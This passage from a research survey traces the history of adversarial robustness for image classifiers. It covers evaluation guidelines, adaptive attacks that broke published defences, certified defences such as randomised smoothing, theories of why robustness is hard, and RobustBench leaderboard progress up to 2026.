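In February 2019 several of the field's best-known attackers and defenders, including Goodfellow and Mądry, published advice on testing defences in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019). They describe robustness as a "negative goal", because the defender has to show that no attack works. They ask researchers who propose a defence to state a precise threat model, attack the complete defence with methods designed for it, and release the code and the trained network. As routine checks, they recommend doubling the number of attack steps to confirm that the result does not change, trying attacks that do not use gradients, and increasing the allowed perturbation until every attack succeeds.

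They worried about how people would use the list, and warned that its items were neither necessary nor sufficient. A useless defence could satisfy all of them, and some of the strongest defences known at the time did not. They wanted a change of attitude, so that researchers who had spent months building a defence would then try as hard as they could to break it.

People did use the list. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers it item by item in an appendix written after the guidelines came out, sometimes in two words ("We reported"). Under adaptive attacks, the appendix lists one that the inventors built for their own model, as the guidelines ask, but it also counts a general-purpose attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017. The guidelines explicitly state that running existing attacks with standard settings is not enough.

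A year later Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, checked whether the advice had worked. They estimated that the share of new defences whose inventors had tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, settled the list before attacking anything, and reported every result. Their attacks broke all thirteen and left most no more robust than an undefended or otherwise ordinary network.

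Breaking these defences required no new techniques. Several inventors had tested their defences with an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier one, but hadn't modified the attack to target their own. Others had stopped their attacks too early. One defence used a group of networks trained to produce different outputs, and its inventors had run PGD for only ten steps.

Two of the thirteen defences seemed robust only because they disrupted the gradient that attacks follow, one deliberately and the other by accident. The deliberate one, *k*-winners-take-all, kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. Even a tiny change to a picture altered which values were kept, so the loss jumped and its gradient was useful only over a very short distance. Its inventors said openly that this was the purpose. Tramèr and his co-authors smoothed out the jumps by averaging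 the gradient over 20,000 random points near the picture at each step of their attack. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from a reported 50% to 0.16%.

One defence, based on error-correcting codes, hid its gradient by accident. Each of several small networks answered a yes-or-no question about the picture, and the program chose the class whose pattern of answers fitted best. The program took exponentials and then logarithms of the same numbers. These steps cancel out mathematically, but the computer lost precision in performing them, and the gradient was lost as a result. Removing the redundant steps and using a better loss function cut accuracy from a reported 57% to below 20%. Running the attack five times towards each of the nine wrong labels cut it to below 5%. The inventors had cited the downward slope of their published accuracy curve as evidence that they were not hiding the gradient,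 but the curve showed nearly 40% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.5, where guessing among ten classes gives 10%.

Some failures did not involve gradients. One detector added random noise to a picture and rejected it if the network's scores shifted too much. Its inventors reported catching 71.4% of attacks. It worked because standard attacks produce pictures that are either unusually close to the boundary between two classes or unusually far beyond it. Tramèr and his co-authors altered a picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class, then made the match hold when noise was added. The detector rejected none of these pictures, although it rejected some unaltered photographs.

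They sent their findings to all thirteen teams. Twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, writes that he had expected the answer to be "undeniably". He found that evaluations had improved, since ten of the thirteen papers contained an adaptive attack, but that the defences were failing in the same way as two years before. He was most worried that many inventors knew about hidden gradients and argued at length, but wrongly, that their defences did not rely on them. He admits at the end that he has not really answered the question.

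Carlini gives three reasons for the stagnation. Evaluation is difficult, especially for people trained in machine learning and not in security. Qualified reviewers are scarce. Each big conference was receiving between fifty and a hundred defences, so by chance a few would reach reviewers who had never tested one. Finally, inventors have little to gain from a thorough test. Somebody who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has a negative result that nobody will publish. He adds that reviewers made this worse by preferring sweeping claims and tending to reject papers that defended well against a narrower kind of attacker.

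### A minus sign

Reviewers in computer security also accepted a defence that could be broken. In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the field's top conferences, accepted Sabre, which filters noise out of a picture and rebuilds it before classification. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes how Carlini broke Sabre four times in about a month.

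The first fault was in Sabre's own evaluation, which used the 2018 trick of attacking as if the cleaning step did not exist. That trick helps when the cleaning step has no usable gradient, but Sabre's had one, and the test code discarded it. Carlini changed one line so that the attack used the real gradient, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to zero at the usual budget of 8/255.

The inventors accepted this result and released new code that also rounded the pixel values. The gradient of their rounding function pointed in the wrong direction almost everywhere, but Carlini got round this by adding one function call. Late in May they released a third version, which rounded the values differently. Carlini broke it the same day by switching off the rounding during the attack. The fourth version, from 4 June, had no rounding.

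When Carlini ran the inventors' own attack on the fourth version of the defence, accuracy rose to 100%. He then reversed the attack's direction by putting a minus sign in front of its step size, and accuracy fell to 4%, well below the 10% that guessing would give. He does not claim to know why the gradients pointed backwards.

He repeated the demonstration in a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He does not name the defence, but the conference and the details match Sabre. The classifier got 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs right. Under the attack supplied with the code, it scored 100% on the subset he used. After he changed one character of the code, it scored 5%.

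Reviewers had reason to be suspicious without running any code. The published paper reported higher accuracy under attack than without one in a speech-recognition test. It also reported about 93% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn any image grey. Carlini gave the language model GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and a screenshot of the paper, and it identified both problems. Because he had told it which passage or figure to look at, this is weak evidence that an automatic reviewer would have caught them unaided, but better evidence that a human reviewer with the checklist could have.

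Sabre's inventors, whose reply Carlini prints in full, objected to the use of GPT-4. They said accuracy was higher under attack because the filter acts more strongly on noisier inputs and improves them. They granted that the argument about grey pictures was sound in theory but said no particular attack was guaranteed to find such changes. This misses the point, since an attacker can make a picture plain grey without an algorithm. They had also taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the most effective of several existing attacks, and had included AutoAttack, a fixed set of automatic attacks from 2020. They considered designing an attack specifically against Sabre a matter for future work. Five years after the guidelines were published, both the inventors and the reviewers at a top conference had missed the requirement that the guidelines put first.

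### What checking a defence took

In the same talk, Carlini says he can tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier works. In *The Adversarial Mind*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, he says the conference defence took him "an hour or 2". He describes the work as engineering, not new science. He has broken many defences before, and he looks for the pattern that the new one fits.

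Those times are for a specialist who already has working code. In 2018 Athalye and his co-authors spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. Four researchers spent two months on the thirteen defences of 2020, or four to five calendar days on each. Even so, an expert could test a defence much faster than its inventors had built it.

There were few such experts. In the interview, Carlini says it is probably true that papers he co-wrote have broken more image-classifier defences than all other papers combined. He says this is because he enjoys the work and gets to it before others do. He also co-wrote all three re-evaluations and the guidelines. A field that relies this much on one person's interests for quality control is less well checked than it looks.

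Anyone with the network can confirm that a defence has been broken, so the small number of attackers matters less for refutations. It matters more when a defence has withstood attack, because the value of that result depends on who attacked it and how hard they tried. For most defences, only the inventors had tried. Adversarial training earned its reputation partly because skilled outsiders spent years trying to bring its figures down without lowering them by much.

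How long a bad defence stood therefore depended mainly on when a specialist attacked it. ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study, went online in May 2019 and stood for about nine months. Another of the thirteen had stood since 2018. Carlini published his first attack on Sabre on 6 May 2024, the month of the conference that had accepted the defence. Many other published defences have never faced such an attack, and there is no good estimate of how long their claims have stood.

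The counts also don't give a failure rate for the field. The 2017 study covered the first seven papers on detection and the 2018 study covered a whole category at one conference, so both are fairly representative of their time, but the thirteen defences in the 2020 study were a selection. Reviewers also stopped many poor defences; Carlini mentions that a lot of obviously flawed papers go online and never reach a conference. Still, seven out of nine in the 2018 study is a bad result for papers that reviewers had accepted.

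In his 2022 slides *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini compares the field with cryptography. Cryptographers took less than six years to produce the encryption standard AES, which he calls basically perfect. After more than six years of work on adversarial examples, researchers had become very good at evaluating defences "if you try hard", but they were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break. Cryptographers also depend on a one-sided check. Nobody has proved that AES is secure, and people trust it because many capable attackers have failed to break it. The one-sided check therefore cannot fully explain why robust classifiers came so slowly.

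## Proofs of robustness and theories of its difficulty, 2018 to 2026

A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated size alters the model's answer. The guarantee holds against every attacker. (The two defences that Athalye and his co-authors set aside in 2018 were of this kind.)

Certificates and attacks together put lower and upper bounds on a model's robust accuracy. Suppose a model still classifies 5,000 of 10,000 photographs correctly under the best known attack, and a proof covers 3,000 of those. Its true robust accuracy then lies between 30% and 50%. Researchers call the lower figure certified accuracy. A better proof can raise it, and a better attack can lower the upper figure.

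Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, reviewed the existing methods for certifying robustness. Some determine whether a harmful change to a given image exists, but nobody had got them to work on networks with more than about 100,000 units. Faster methods are conservative and sometimes fail to certify an image that is actually safe. None of the methods for certifying neural networks directly had worked on ImageNet, which has large photographs and 1,000 classes.

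### A majority vote under noise

Cohen and his co-authors used a method called randomised smoothing, which does not require anyone to analyse the network. To classify a picture, a program makes many copies, adds fresh random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on every copy and returns the most common label. Other researchers had already proved guarantees for such a vote, and Cohen and his co-authors worked out the strongest one possible. If a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, the vote stays the same for every alteration shorter than

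$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes, as in the 2013 search. The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each colour value, where values run from 0 to 1. $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve. For example, 90% of the curve lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above its middle, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$.

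Suppose that the noise level is 0.5 and that the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of the horse photograph "horse" and the other 10% "frog". Then

$$R=\frac{0.5}{2}\big(1.28-(-1.28)\big)\approx 0.64$$

No alteration shorter than 0.64 can change the outcome. On a picture with 3,072 numbers, the noise has a typical length of about 28, more than forty times that of the longest alteration the certificate covers.

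The proof starts from the worst classifier for the defender. It labels pictures "horse" on one side of a flat boundary and "frog" on the other, and the attack pushes the horse straight towards that boundary. Since 90% of the noisy copies fall on the horse side, the boundary must be 1.28 times the noise level away, or 0.64. An alteration of length 0.3 moves all the copies closer to the boundary, but about 75% of them stay on the horse side, so "horse" still wins. The vote is tied only when the alteration reaches 0.64. Every other classifier with the same 90% withstands alterations at least as large, so the guarantee applies to any network. Proving a larger guarantee would require knowing more about the network than its vote shares.

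In 2018, attackers beat randomised defences by averaging over the random choices. This doesn't help them here, because the guarantee already applies to the average.

The guarantee takes a lot of computing. Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and his co-authors estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and used a cautious lower figure. If 90,000 copies came out as "horse", the radius would shrink from 0.64 to about 0.63, and there would be at most one chance in a thousand that the certificate was wrong. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card. At that rate the full set of 50,000 test pictures takes over 1,500 hours, as *RRISE* (2026) points out. (Classifying a picture without certifying it needs only about a hundred copies and took 0.15 seconds.)

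### Certified accuracy since 2019

The best ImageNet results found for 2025 are in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a 2022 method in which a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns by cleaning up noisy pictures, removes the noise from each copy before the classifier sees it. The cleaned pictures are slightly wrong, so the researchers looked for the noise that led to the most misleading ones and trained the classifier on those.

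| Radius | Certified accuracy, 2019 | Clean accuracy, 2019 | Certified accuracy, 2025 | Clean accuracy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 74% | 79% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 64% | 79% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 40% | 68% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 29% | 68% |

The 2025 figures come from only 100 photographs, so the 74% could easily be off by eight or nine points. Hedayatnia and his co-authors compared their ImageNet results only with earlier diffusion-based ones, and a better result may exist.

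Larger radii need more noise, which hides more of the image, so clean accuracy in the table falls as the radius grows. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports 88.6% accuracy for a larger classifier of the same family without noise. The 2025 system also has to run a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million on each of 10,000 noisy copies of an image.

These radii are small. An alteration of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers of an ImageNet photograph, changes each number by a third of one brightness step. An attacker who uses all of the usual budget on the small photograph of a horse makes an alteration of length 1.74.

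Other researchers build the guarantee into the network. A network has Lipschitz constant $K$ if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than $K$ times that distance. If a two-class network gives an image a score of 0.3, where positive scores mean "horse", and $K$ is 1, no alteration shorter than 0.3 can bring the score down to zero. The certificate takes a single run of the network, and it is certain rather than very probable. However, the constants of successive layers multiply. If each of 32 layers has a constant of 1.2, the product is about 342, and the guaranteed radius shrinks from 0.3 to less than 0.001. Designers therefore use layers that preserve distances exactly, but this restricts what the network can learn.

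*Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), describes ten years of such designs and a narrowing gap between the robustness that can be proved and the robustness measured in tests. The gap is still wide on ImageNet. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained a network of this kind with two billion parameters and certified 22.4% of photographs at a radius of 1, with a clean accuracy of 41%. Smoothing certified 64%, with a clean accuracy of 79%.

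### Whether proofs brought faster progress

Proofs did prevent one kind of wasted work. If the mathematics and the code are right, nobody can overturn a certified result with a stronger attack, as Tramèr and his co-authors did with the claims of thirteen other defences in 2020. Researchers could therefore compare a new certificate with an old one and keep the better.

But the scores rose slowly. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at the smallest radius in the table rose by 25 points in six years. On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy for a network with a built-in guarantee, trained only on the standard pictures, rose from 62.6% in 2021 to 73.2% in 2026 at a radius of 0.14. Defences without proofs gained about as much. Mądry and his co-authors measured 46% on CIFAR-10 in 2017, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) lists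 a network from 2023 at 71% under a stronger test. The comparison is rough, because the threat models differ and fewer people may have worked on certificates, but it gives no sign that a two-sided check made the field faster.

Much of the gain on ImageNet also came from outside the field, because the later systems used large image generators and classifiers that other people had built for other purposes. Cohen and his co-authors had remarked that smoothing reduces robust classification to ordinary classification of noisy pictures, which machine learning already did well. Hedayatnia and colleagues also compared methods on CIFAR-10 using the same 110-layer classifier, and those results are less encouraging. At a radius of 0.5, their own method certified 62.8%, compared with 43% for the original 2019 method and 63.4% for another method from 2019. At a radius of 1, the best score rose from 39.6%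 to 46.6%.

Proofs of robustness also need to be checked. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying 76.1% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius measured by the sum of absolute pixel changes, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. The new method is nearly ten times faster because it replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network. Networks are not linear, so a gain this large should be accepted only after checking that the guarantee accounts for the approximation error.

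### Whether robust learning needs more data

Researchers have proposed many reasons why robustness is hard but, as Salvatore and colleagues say, have not agreed on one. Some proposals include theorems, but these are about simplified, mathematically defined data, and nobody has proved that photographs behave the same way.

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved one such theorem in 2018. As Salvatore and his co-authors summarize it, learning to classify examples drawn from bell curves in $d$ dimensions takes many more examples if the classifier must be robust, and the number needed grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt d$. For a picture with 3,072 numbers $\sqrt d$ is about 55, and for an ImageNet photograph it is about 388. These figures suggest that the shortage gets worse as pictures get larger, though they are not estimates of how many times more photographs anyone needs.

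If the theory applies to photographs, extra training data should raise robust accuracy more than it raises clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues give figures that allow a test. They trained a network of the same size on CIFAR-10 with and without extra pictures from a diffusion model:

| | Standard pictures only | With generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 85.0% | 88.2% |
| Certified accuracy, radius 0.14 | 73.2% | 79.2% |
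| Certified accuracy, radius 0.28 | 58.8% | 68.0% |
| Certified accuracy, radius 0.42 | 43.3% | 54.9% |

The generated pictures added 3 points to clean accuracy and almost 12 to certified accuracy at the largest radius. When the researchers enlarged the network further without these pictures, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell. This agrees with Christiano's guess in 2018 that robustness takes both a bigger network and more data. It is weaker support for his hope that enough of both would solve the problem, because doubling the network's size while using the generated pictures raised certified accuracy at the largest radius by less than one more point, to 55.8%.

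### Whether robustness conflicts with accuracy

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks with higher robust accuracy after adversarial training tend to have lower clean accuracy. Cohen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they increased the noise.

An invented example shows how such a conflict can be unavoidable. Suppose that a classifier has to tell horses from frogs using one sturdy clue, which is right 90% of the time and which no attacker can change, and 600 faint ones. Each faint clue is a number that averages +0.1 for horses and −0.1 for frogs, with random variation ten times as large. One faint clue is nearly useless, but the sum of all 600 gives the right answer 99.3% of the time. If an attacker lowers each of a horse's faint clues by 0.2, they look exactly like a frog's, while the sturdy clue usually still indicates a horse. An unaltered frog whose sturdy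 clue is wrong looks the same, so the classifier must give both animals the same answer. A classifier that relies on the faint clues is over 99% accurate when nobody attacks it and almost always wrong when somebody does, while one that relies on the sturdy clue is 90% accurate in both cases.

In this example the conflict follows from arithmetic, but photographs may be different. People recognise horses very accurately, and the changes that fool networks do not fool them, so photographs contain enough information for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Hu and his co-authors also found that clean and certified accuracy rise together when the data or the network improves. But among networks that their predecessors trained on the same data, the one with the best certified accuracy at the largest radius (49.0%) had the worst clean accuracy (71.6%). The conflict seems real for a given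 method and amount of data, but it is unknown how far it persists with better methods and more data.

### Patterns that people do not see

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they use patterns that predict the label but that people cannot perceive, such as the faint clues in the example. On this theory, a network that changes its answer after a tiny alteration is still correctly applying what it learned, since the alteration replaced the horse's faint patterns with a frog's.

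The theory explains why the magnified adversarial changes of 2013 often fooled networks trained on different pictures. If the patterns are in the data, all of those networks would have learned them. The theory also explains why adversarial training lowers accuracy, since the network has to stop using useful patterns.

Salvatore and colleagues object that such patterns cannot be the whole explanation. In their measurements, the entire set of pictures that a robust network classifies as a horse has a different shape, so the difference goes beyond no longer using certain patterns.

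### A horse in 3,060 dimensions

That measurement is the basis of their own theory. They consider all the pictures, including meaningless ones, to which a network gives a particular label with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set for "horse", they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They do this many times and ask in how many independent directions the resulting pictures vary. One of their two measures is

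$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the amount of variation in direction $j$. If the pictures vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 20.

The measure is about 10 for real CIFAR-10 photographs of a single class, but about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for the pictures that an ordinary network puts in that class. On ImageNet the figures are about 20 and over 130,000. Nearly all the pictures that the network classifies as horses look like noise to a person. The researchers call this gap exponential misalignment, because the volume of a set typically grows exponentially with its number of dimensions.

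A set that extends in almost every direction comes close to almost every picture. For two pictures of random noise, each made of 3,072 numbers, the squared difference between corresponding numbers averages 1/6, so the squared distance between the pictures averages 3,072/6, or 512. If one picture is replaced by a set that reaches far enough in $d$ directions, only the remaining $3{,}072-d$ directions contribute, and the squared distance drops to about $(3{,}072-d)/6$, which is 510 for a set with 10 dimensions and 2 for one with 3,060. Salvatore and his co-authors derive this for ellipsoids and add a term for points that lie beyond the ellipsoid's edge. With that term, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50.

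The derivation is sound for ellipsoids, within its approximations, but it does not explain the strength of real attacks. The full budget of 8/255 has a squared length of only 3. The toy model explains why distance should shrink as dimensions increase, but the case for the theory depends on measurements of real networks.

The researchers therefore tested 18 networks, with robust accuracies from zero to over 70%. As they predicted, the more robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions, and those sets were farther from random pictures. Results on ImageNet followed the same trend. Even in the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, the sets had about 250 dimensions, compared with 10 for photographs. In a few classes whose sets had the fewest dimensions, such as the horses and deer of one highly robust network, the sampled pictures began to look like the animals.

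This correlation is striking, but it does not show which property causes the other. None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to have fewer dimensions. Training a network that way and then measuring its robustness would be a better test. Some of the difference in dimensions may also come from the 90% confidence threshold. Robust networks are usually only 60 to 70% confident about photographs that they classify correctly, while ordinary ones often exceed 95%, so the threshold selects a more extreme set of pictures from a robust network.

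Other theorists have proposed that adversarial examples are inevitable when inputs have very many dimensions. Salvatore and his co-authors reply that training might reduce the number of dimensions in a network's set, even though the number of pixels is fixed. If they are right, robustness is very hard but not impossible.

### Robust models and human judgement

A network that became robust at the usual budget might still not classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. For example, one classifier chose "lion" and the other chose "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

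Each classifier agreed with people on 49 to 51% of the pictures designed for it, which is no better than chance. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. The design partly explains the classifiers' scores. The two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them agreed with any given person, and the four had to average 50%. But one classifier could still have done much better than the rest. In a simulation, a classifier that drew its boundaries where people do scored about 86%.

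A fairer comparison used 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree measurably more with people. This is some evidence against the hope that robustness and human-like perception will develop together, but the classifiers were all near the top of the same leaderboard, and a wider range might show a trend.

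The classifiers' robustness scores are consistent with this result because they cover only small changes to natural photographs, and the generated pictures were not limited to such changes. The result bears on Gao's suggestion that researchers could aim for a property stricter than alignment but easier to verify. Robustness within a small distance is comparatively easy to verify, but it is not stricter than seeing as people do. A network could be certified robust on every photograph in a test set and still classify a lion as a race car in a picture that no certificate covers.

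## Measured progress on a shared benchmark, 2020 to 2026

Before 2020, researchers who proposed a defence chose how to attack it, so scores from different papers were rarely comparable. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to adjust, and recommended it as the minimum test for any new defence.

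### Four attacks with no settings

Two of the four attacks are improved versions of PGD, the standard attack that takes many small steps. The user of PGD has to choose a step size. Steps that are too large can skip past the most damaging pictures, and the attack makes little progress if they are too small. The improved versions adjust the step size automatically, starting at twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, the program halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped rising. It then resumes from the most damaging picture found so far.

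PGD has another weakness, which comes from the loss it normally uses. Suppose a network multiplies all its scores by a large constant. Its labels stay the same, but its probability for the correct label gets so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. One of the two improved versions therefore uses a ratio of scores as its loss:

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

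Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct label, $\max_{i\neq y}z_i$ is the highest score among the wrong labels, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If a network scores a picture of a horse 9 for "horse", 6 for "frog" and 3 for "deer", the ratio is −3/6, or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change the ratio. The attack succeeds when the ratio is above zero, because a wrong label then outscores the correct one. For one network from 2019, the automatic attack with the usual loss left accuracy at 80%, hardly below its clean accuracy. With a form of the ratio aimed at each wrong label in turn, accuracy fell to 41%.

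The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, without using a gradient. A picture counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks.

The variety matters because each attack fails badly on some network. Against one defence, the attack with the usual loss left accuracy at 89%, while the attack with the ratio reduced it to zero. Another network used *k*-winners-take-all, the defence designed to disrupt its own gradient. FAB did not reduce that network's accuracy at all, but Square Attack cut it from 79% to 20%.

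Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers and measured lower robust accuracy than published for all but one, with a drop of more than 10 points for 13 of them. The exception's original evaluation used 200-step PGD from 180 starting points, which takes far more computation, and its result differed from AutoAttack's by 0.03 points. One CIFAR-10 defence from 2019 fell from a published 66.9% to 26.9%. Several defences that had claimed the best robustness of their time scored below the 44.0% of the 2017 network by Mądry and his co-authors.

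### What the leaderboard admits

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. To enter a network, researchers need a public paper and must share the trained weights with the maintainers, who run the attack themselves. Anyone may submit a stronger attack, and the maintainers then rank the network by the lowest score anyone has obtained.

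The benchmark excludes defences whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, such as classifiers that round pixel values. It also excludes classifiers that use randomness, because the same picture can get different labels on different runs and the gradients are noisy. It excludes classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each picture before labelling it, too, because computing a gradient through that procedure is very hard or takes a great deal of computation.

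Defences like these need attacks designed by hand, and no automatic test handles them reliably. Croce and his co-authors argue that such defences often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, unless they come with a proof. They grant that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard. For example, the rule against randomness excludes randomised smoothing, even though its robustness is mathematically guaranteed.

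AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. It scored the *k*-winners-take-all network at 18.5%, and the maintainers lowered that to 7.4% by running Square Attack 30 times instead of once. They then added an automatic warning that appears when Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, which is a sign of a hidden gradient.

### The record on CIFAR-10

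The table tracks the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, as listed on RobustBench in April 2026. Robust error is the share of images a network misclassifies under attack. The fifth column gives the best score among networks trained only on the 50,000 standard images, and the last column counts the listed networks by year of publication.

| Year | Best robust accuracy | Gain in points | Cut in robust error | Best with standard pictures only | Networks listed |
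|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | – | – | 44.04% | 1 |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 15.49 | 28% | 53.08% | 18 |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 6.34 | 16% | 57.14% | 25 |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 0.69 | 2% | 57.71% | 23 |
| 2022 | 66.56% | 0 | 0 | 58.04% | 17 |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 4.51 | 13% | 58.04% | 4 |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 2.64 | 9% | 58.09% | 10 |
| 2025 | 73.71% | 0 | 0 | 58.09% | 0 |
| 2026, to April | 73.71% | 0 | 0 | 58.09% | 0 |

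From 2018 to 2024 the record rose by 29.7 points, or about five points a year, and robust error fell by about 12% a year. Extending the period to 2026 lowers the rates to under four points and 9% a year.

Almost all of the progress since 2020 required more training pictures. The best score among networks trained only on the standard set has risen by less than one point since October 2020. The record holders of 2019 to 2021 added real photographs from outside that set. The two papers that raised the record in 2023 each used 50 million pictures from diffusion models, and the 2024 paper used 300 million. This agrees with the theory that robust learning needs more data. It also means that much of the later progress depended on people who were building image generators for other reasons, as happened with certified defences.

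The size of the gain depended little on the number of attempts. Researchers published 40 of the listed networks in 2021 and 2022, raising the record by 0.69 points, and four in 2023, raising it by 4.51 points.

### A record that did not last

In June 2024, *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) claimed a higher record than the one in the table. It added a small operation to networks that had already gone through adversarial training. Each channel in a network produces values that cluster around an average. The operation replaces values close to that average with the average itself and leaves the others unchanged. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information about the label but give an attacker something to exploit.

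The operation raised the 2024 record network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But once the network replaces a value with an average, that value no longer responds to small changes in the picture, so its gradient is zero. Amini and his co-authors acknowledged that their method hides the gradient in this way. They reported that it also helped against attacks that use no gradient, and that attacks designed for it lowered accuracy only slightly.

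The stronger attack that RobustBench now lists uses AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, changed only to compute the gradient as if the flat stretch were sloped. Athalye and his co-authors published this technique in 2018. The attack lowered accuracy to 73.10%.

| Network and pictures | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 record network, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
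| 2023 record network, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| 2023 record network, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the network with MeanSparse now scores below the same network without it, so the claimed gain no longer appears. The differences are small and the two versions did not face identical attacks, so it would be rash to conclude that MeanSparse does harm.

Similarly, a defence from 2021 scored 71.28%, which would have been that year's record, but its score fell to 64.20% on pictures altered to fool the network it was based on. Such corrections are rare. Of the 98 defended networks on the CIFAR-10 list, only four have been brought more than half a point below their AutoAttack score by another attack. This suggests that AutoAttack is usually close to the strongest attack known, though nobody may have tried anything else on many of the networks.

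### Harder sets of pictures

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs, in 100 classes instead of ten. According to RobustBench, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 28.4% in 2019, 36.9% in 2020 and 42.7% in 2023. No defence on the list has beaten the 2023 figure, so the best one still fails on more than half of the photographs.

Progress was faster on ImageNet, where the usual budget for the larger photographs is a smaller 4/255. In 2020 Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 27.6% for a 2019 network, using 1,000 pictures. By 2024 Amini and colleagues had a starting network with a robust accuracy of 59.6% and a clean accuracy of 78.9%. They reported a robust accuracy of 62.1% after adding MeanSparse, but they measured it with AutoAttack, and the score may not hold under the attack that removed the gains on CIFAR. Nearly all the robust ImageNet networks trained only on the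 standard set of more than a million pictures, so a shortage of data may have mattered less there. The leading networks also used designs that other researchers had developed for ordinary image recognition.

### Predicting the cost of further progress

The holders of the 2024 record wanted to know whether CIFAR-10 was unsolved only because nobody had used enough computing. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million generated pictures. They used image generators at seven levels of quality and made more than 200 training runs. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and its training data. For a generator whose pictures matched real ones perfectly, the formula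 is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training pictures. The loss $L$ combines performance on ordinary and attacked pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows, but the 0.48 always remains.

Because the exponents are small, reducing either term takes a large increase in scale. Halving the first term takes a network 18 times as large, since $2^{1/0.24}\approx 18$, and halving the second takes 20 times as many pictures. The computing required grows with the product of network size and number of pictures, so halving both terms takes more than 360 times as much.

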